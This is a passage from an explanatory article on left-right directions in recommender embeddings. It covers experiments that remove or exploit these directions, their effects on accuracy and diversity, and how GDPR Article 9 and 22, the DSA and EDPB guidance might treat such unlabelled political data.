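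Users on the left and right tended to start with sites that matched their leaning and end up with centrist ones. The share of "hyper-center" outlets, the researchers' term for the most cited traditional media, grew, while the shares of left-wing and right-wing outlets fell.

The accuracy score for the top ten suggestions had been 0.35 over all users. It fell by 0.02 for users on the moderate right and by 0.11 for users on the far left. Faverjon and colleagues call these losses marginal, which describes the moderate right's loss better than the far left's. The far left's loss equals almost a third of the overall score, though these users may have started above the average. They probably lost the most because the left-wing component was the more sharply political of the two.

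Political diversity fell, whereas it rose in the X experiment. Both teams measured it by the spread of left-right positions in a user's list, so the measure doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the result depends on which sites or accounts remain to be recommended. Most people in the panel shared a mixture of partisan and mainstream sites. A list with five sites at 2 and five at 5 has a standard deviation of 1.5. If more mainstream sites replace the partisan ones, all ten have the same position and the standard deviation falls to 0. The accounts that X suggests may not include a similar group of mainstream accounts. If a list of fifty left-wing accounts gains some right-wing accounts that post about the same subjects, its spread increases.

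The measure also gives each site a single position, the average position of the people who shared it. Ten mainstream newspapers therefore count as having almost no diversity, even if their articles disagree with one another.

Weakening the political components is therefore not neutral. In this experiment, it moved traffic towards established media, which a platform's critics on the left and right could reasonably call outcome bias. The researchers do not recommend that platforms do this, and they point out that any recommender imposes some norm about who sees what, whether or not its engineers intended it.

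Neither team tested its changes on live users. The French recommender's accuracy is how well it predicts links that people had already shared, which can't show whether they would have come to like something different. It is also unclear whether more diverse suggestions would make people less hostile to their political opponents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. Paudel and Bernstein review evidence on both sides. People with strong views can become more polarised when exposed to opposing ones, while people with moderate views seem less likely to. People who discuss politics across party lines also tend to be less hostile to the other party, but that may be because tolerant people are more willing to have such discussions.

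### Diversifying without removing anything

A recommender can also use its political information to show people views from the other side. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works better than deleting the information. Outlets on one side produce most of the coverage of some subjects, so a recommender without this information may give people one-sided lists on those subjects.

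Their program splits each article's vector into a half that predicts political slant and a half that doesn't, and keeps only the half that does. A user's political vector is a weighted average over the articles they have read. The program then represents the user by the distances from this vector to those of nine reference users, one for each type of voter in a survey of Americans. To choose articles, it finds the eight users whose pattern of distances is most unlike this user's, adds people similar to those eight, and recommends articles this group has read.

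The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated users and compared it with an ordinary method that recommends what similar readers liked.

| Measure | Similar readers | Opposing readers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations the user would click | 64% | 41% |
| Distance between recommended articles and past reading on the same topic (0 to 4) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Evenness of the mix from very liberal to very conservative (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

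The method reliably finds articles from a different perspective, but it reduces clicks by about a third. Earl and colleagues count this fall as a success because they wanted to recommend articles outside users' habits, but a platform that earns money from engagement would not. The simulation doesn't measure persuasion or hostility, because its users had fixed probabilities of clicking on each kind of article and could not change their minds.

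The balance also differed between groups. Recommendations to the "solid liberals" averaged almost exactly in the centre (+0.05 on a scale from −2 to +2), while recommendations to the "core conservatives" averaged slightly to the left (−0.38). The researchers suggest that solid liberals, the largest group, differ so consistently from everyone else that the program often selects them as the opposing group.

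The recommendations depend heavily on how opponents are chosen. When the researchers picked them directly from users' ratings, without the political coordinates, the core conservatives got 107 recommendations about technology, all from very liberal outlets. With the coordinates, the recommendations averaged −0.91 and included both milder and stronger articles. But using the coordinates requires the system to build an explicit political profile of every reader, which is the kind of profiling European privacy law restricts most.

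### What the rules cover

The restriction on political data mentioned earlier comes from Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The most realistic of its exceptions for a platform is the user's explicit consent. Article 22 gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with tighter limits if the decision uses Article 9 data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since February 2024, adds rules for online platforms.

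The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how the two laws interact in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which it adopted in final form on 17 September 2026. The table combines these rules with the likely effect of removing a partisan direction.

| Rule | What it requires | What removal would achieve |
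|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Explicit consent or another exception for data that reveals political opinions | Perhaps something, but the user's list of follows still reveals their politics |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Safeguards for purely automated decisions with significant effects | Little, unless a suggestion counts as such a decision |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | No adverts targeted by profiling with Article 9 data | Lower risk, if the adverts use the same vectors |
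| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer a recommender option without profiling | Nothing, because the edited vectors still profile the user's interests |

The advertising rule is the strictest. According to the EDPB, it applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and an exception under Article 9, so a user's consent doesn't lift the ban. Twitter fed its follow-based vectors into its advertising model. If a left-right direction in such vectors counts as political data, using them to select adverts could be unlawful for every user.

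The guidelines are more tentative about recommendations. The EDPB thinks it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content is a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences for that person. Suggesting an account to follow seems unlikely to reach that level. The guidelines are firmer about the option without profiling. Platforms should present both options equally, not nudge users towards profiling, and stop collecting data for profiling while it is turned off.

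The draft had drawn 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations. According to the EDPB (2026) report on the consultation, one respondent warned that applying Article 9 to data that platforms process incidentally could hinder the removal of illegal and harmful content. Industry groups also wanted more recognition of the benefits of profiling, while civil society organisations wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. The final version clarifies that not all recommender systems pose risks.

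### Is an unlabelled direction political data?

A recommender that predicts a person's interests does profiling under the GDPR's general definition, whatever its vectors contain. The dispute is whether it also processes political opinions when no one set it up to do so and none of the numbers in its vectors is labeled political.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it ruled, in a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests, that publishing the name of a person's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. Data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait therefore gets the same protection as data that states it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company meant to obtain it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) concluded from the draft guidelines that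 a company needs an Article 9 exception to infer sensitive data from people's engagement, and should otherwise avoid the processing.

On this reading, X's embedding contained political data from the moment training produced a usable left-right direction. Regulators would have to decide how accurate such a direction must be to count, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that many AI systems could turn out to break the law. A correlation of 0.887 might be high enough, but the answer is much less obvious for 0.5, or for a music service whose listeners' tastes happen to differ by party. The follow graph raises the same problem before anyone trains a model, since correspondence analysis can recover left-right positions directly from the table of follows. Deleting the direction from the vectors would therefore do little good while the platform keeps the table.

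The narrower reading is that the numbers become political data only when someone infers users' politics from them, for example by fitting a direction to known positions and scoring users on it. This matches how engineers see the system, since nobody can tell a user's politics from a vector of 256 unlabelled numbers without comparing it with those of users whose politics are known. Under this reading, ordinary recommenders would stay lawful, and the rules would apply to companies that deliberately sort people by opinion.

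It also leaves a large gap. Suppose a party gives a platform a list of its donors and asks it to advertise to users with similar vectors. The platform never computes a left-right score, but the adverts reach the party's likely supporters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that if the rules don't cover such profiles, platforms could also use their own methods for interpreting embeddings to target people by politics and still comply. Even if using the left-right direction were banned, a platform could use another trait that correlates with it.

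The narrower reading is harder to defend because the court treats intentions as irrelevant, but neither ruling was about a learned representation. Anyone can infer sexual orientation from the name of someone's partner, whereas inferring politics from an embedding requires left-right scores for thousands of other people. A court could treat that as a minor technical step, especially for a company with X's resources, or as the point at which the political data is created.

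The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, a pending amendment to the GDPR, would leave this question open. It keeps Article 9's definition of sensitive data but adds an exception for developing and operating AI systems. To use the exception, a company would have to take measures to avoid such data and remove any it identifies in a model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs. Projection could meet that duty, but a regulator would have to decide whether the data counts as removed if nonlinear traces remain.

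### Checking for the direction requires political data

A platform can't find or remove a left-right direction without knowing the politics of some accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti needed left-right positions for 8,249 users, and their procedure uses them again on every pass to decide whether to continue. This is especially awkward under the narrower reading, because a company holds no political data until it creates some by auditing itself.

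Researchers can use the exceptions for scientific work if they complete the required paperwork. Faverjon and colleagues declared their processing of political data in their institution's GDPR register in 2020 and 2021, and a research ethics committee approved it. Outside researchers who want to test a live platform also depend on Article 40 of the DSA, which covers access to platform data. The EDPB left that article out of its September guidelines and plans to address it separately.

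A platform could reduce the problem by using only politicians to find the axis, since their party membership is public. It could then remove the direction between the party averages from everyone's vector without scoring ordinary users. But the test with random labels showed that a few hundred politicians give an unreliable direction in 256 dimensions. The platform also could not confirm that the removal had worked for ordinary users.

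A better option is to ask several thousand users for explicit consent to use their self-described politics. The platform could use some of their answers to find the political direction in the embeddings and the rest to check the edited recommendations. Volunteers differ from other users, so the panel would need to include people of different ages and from both sides of politics.
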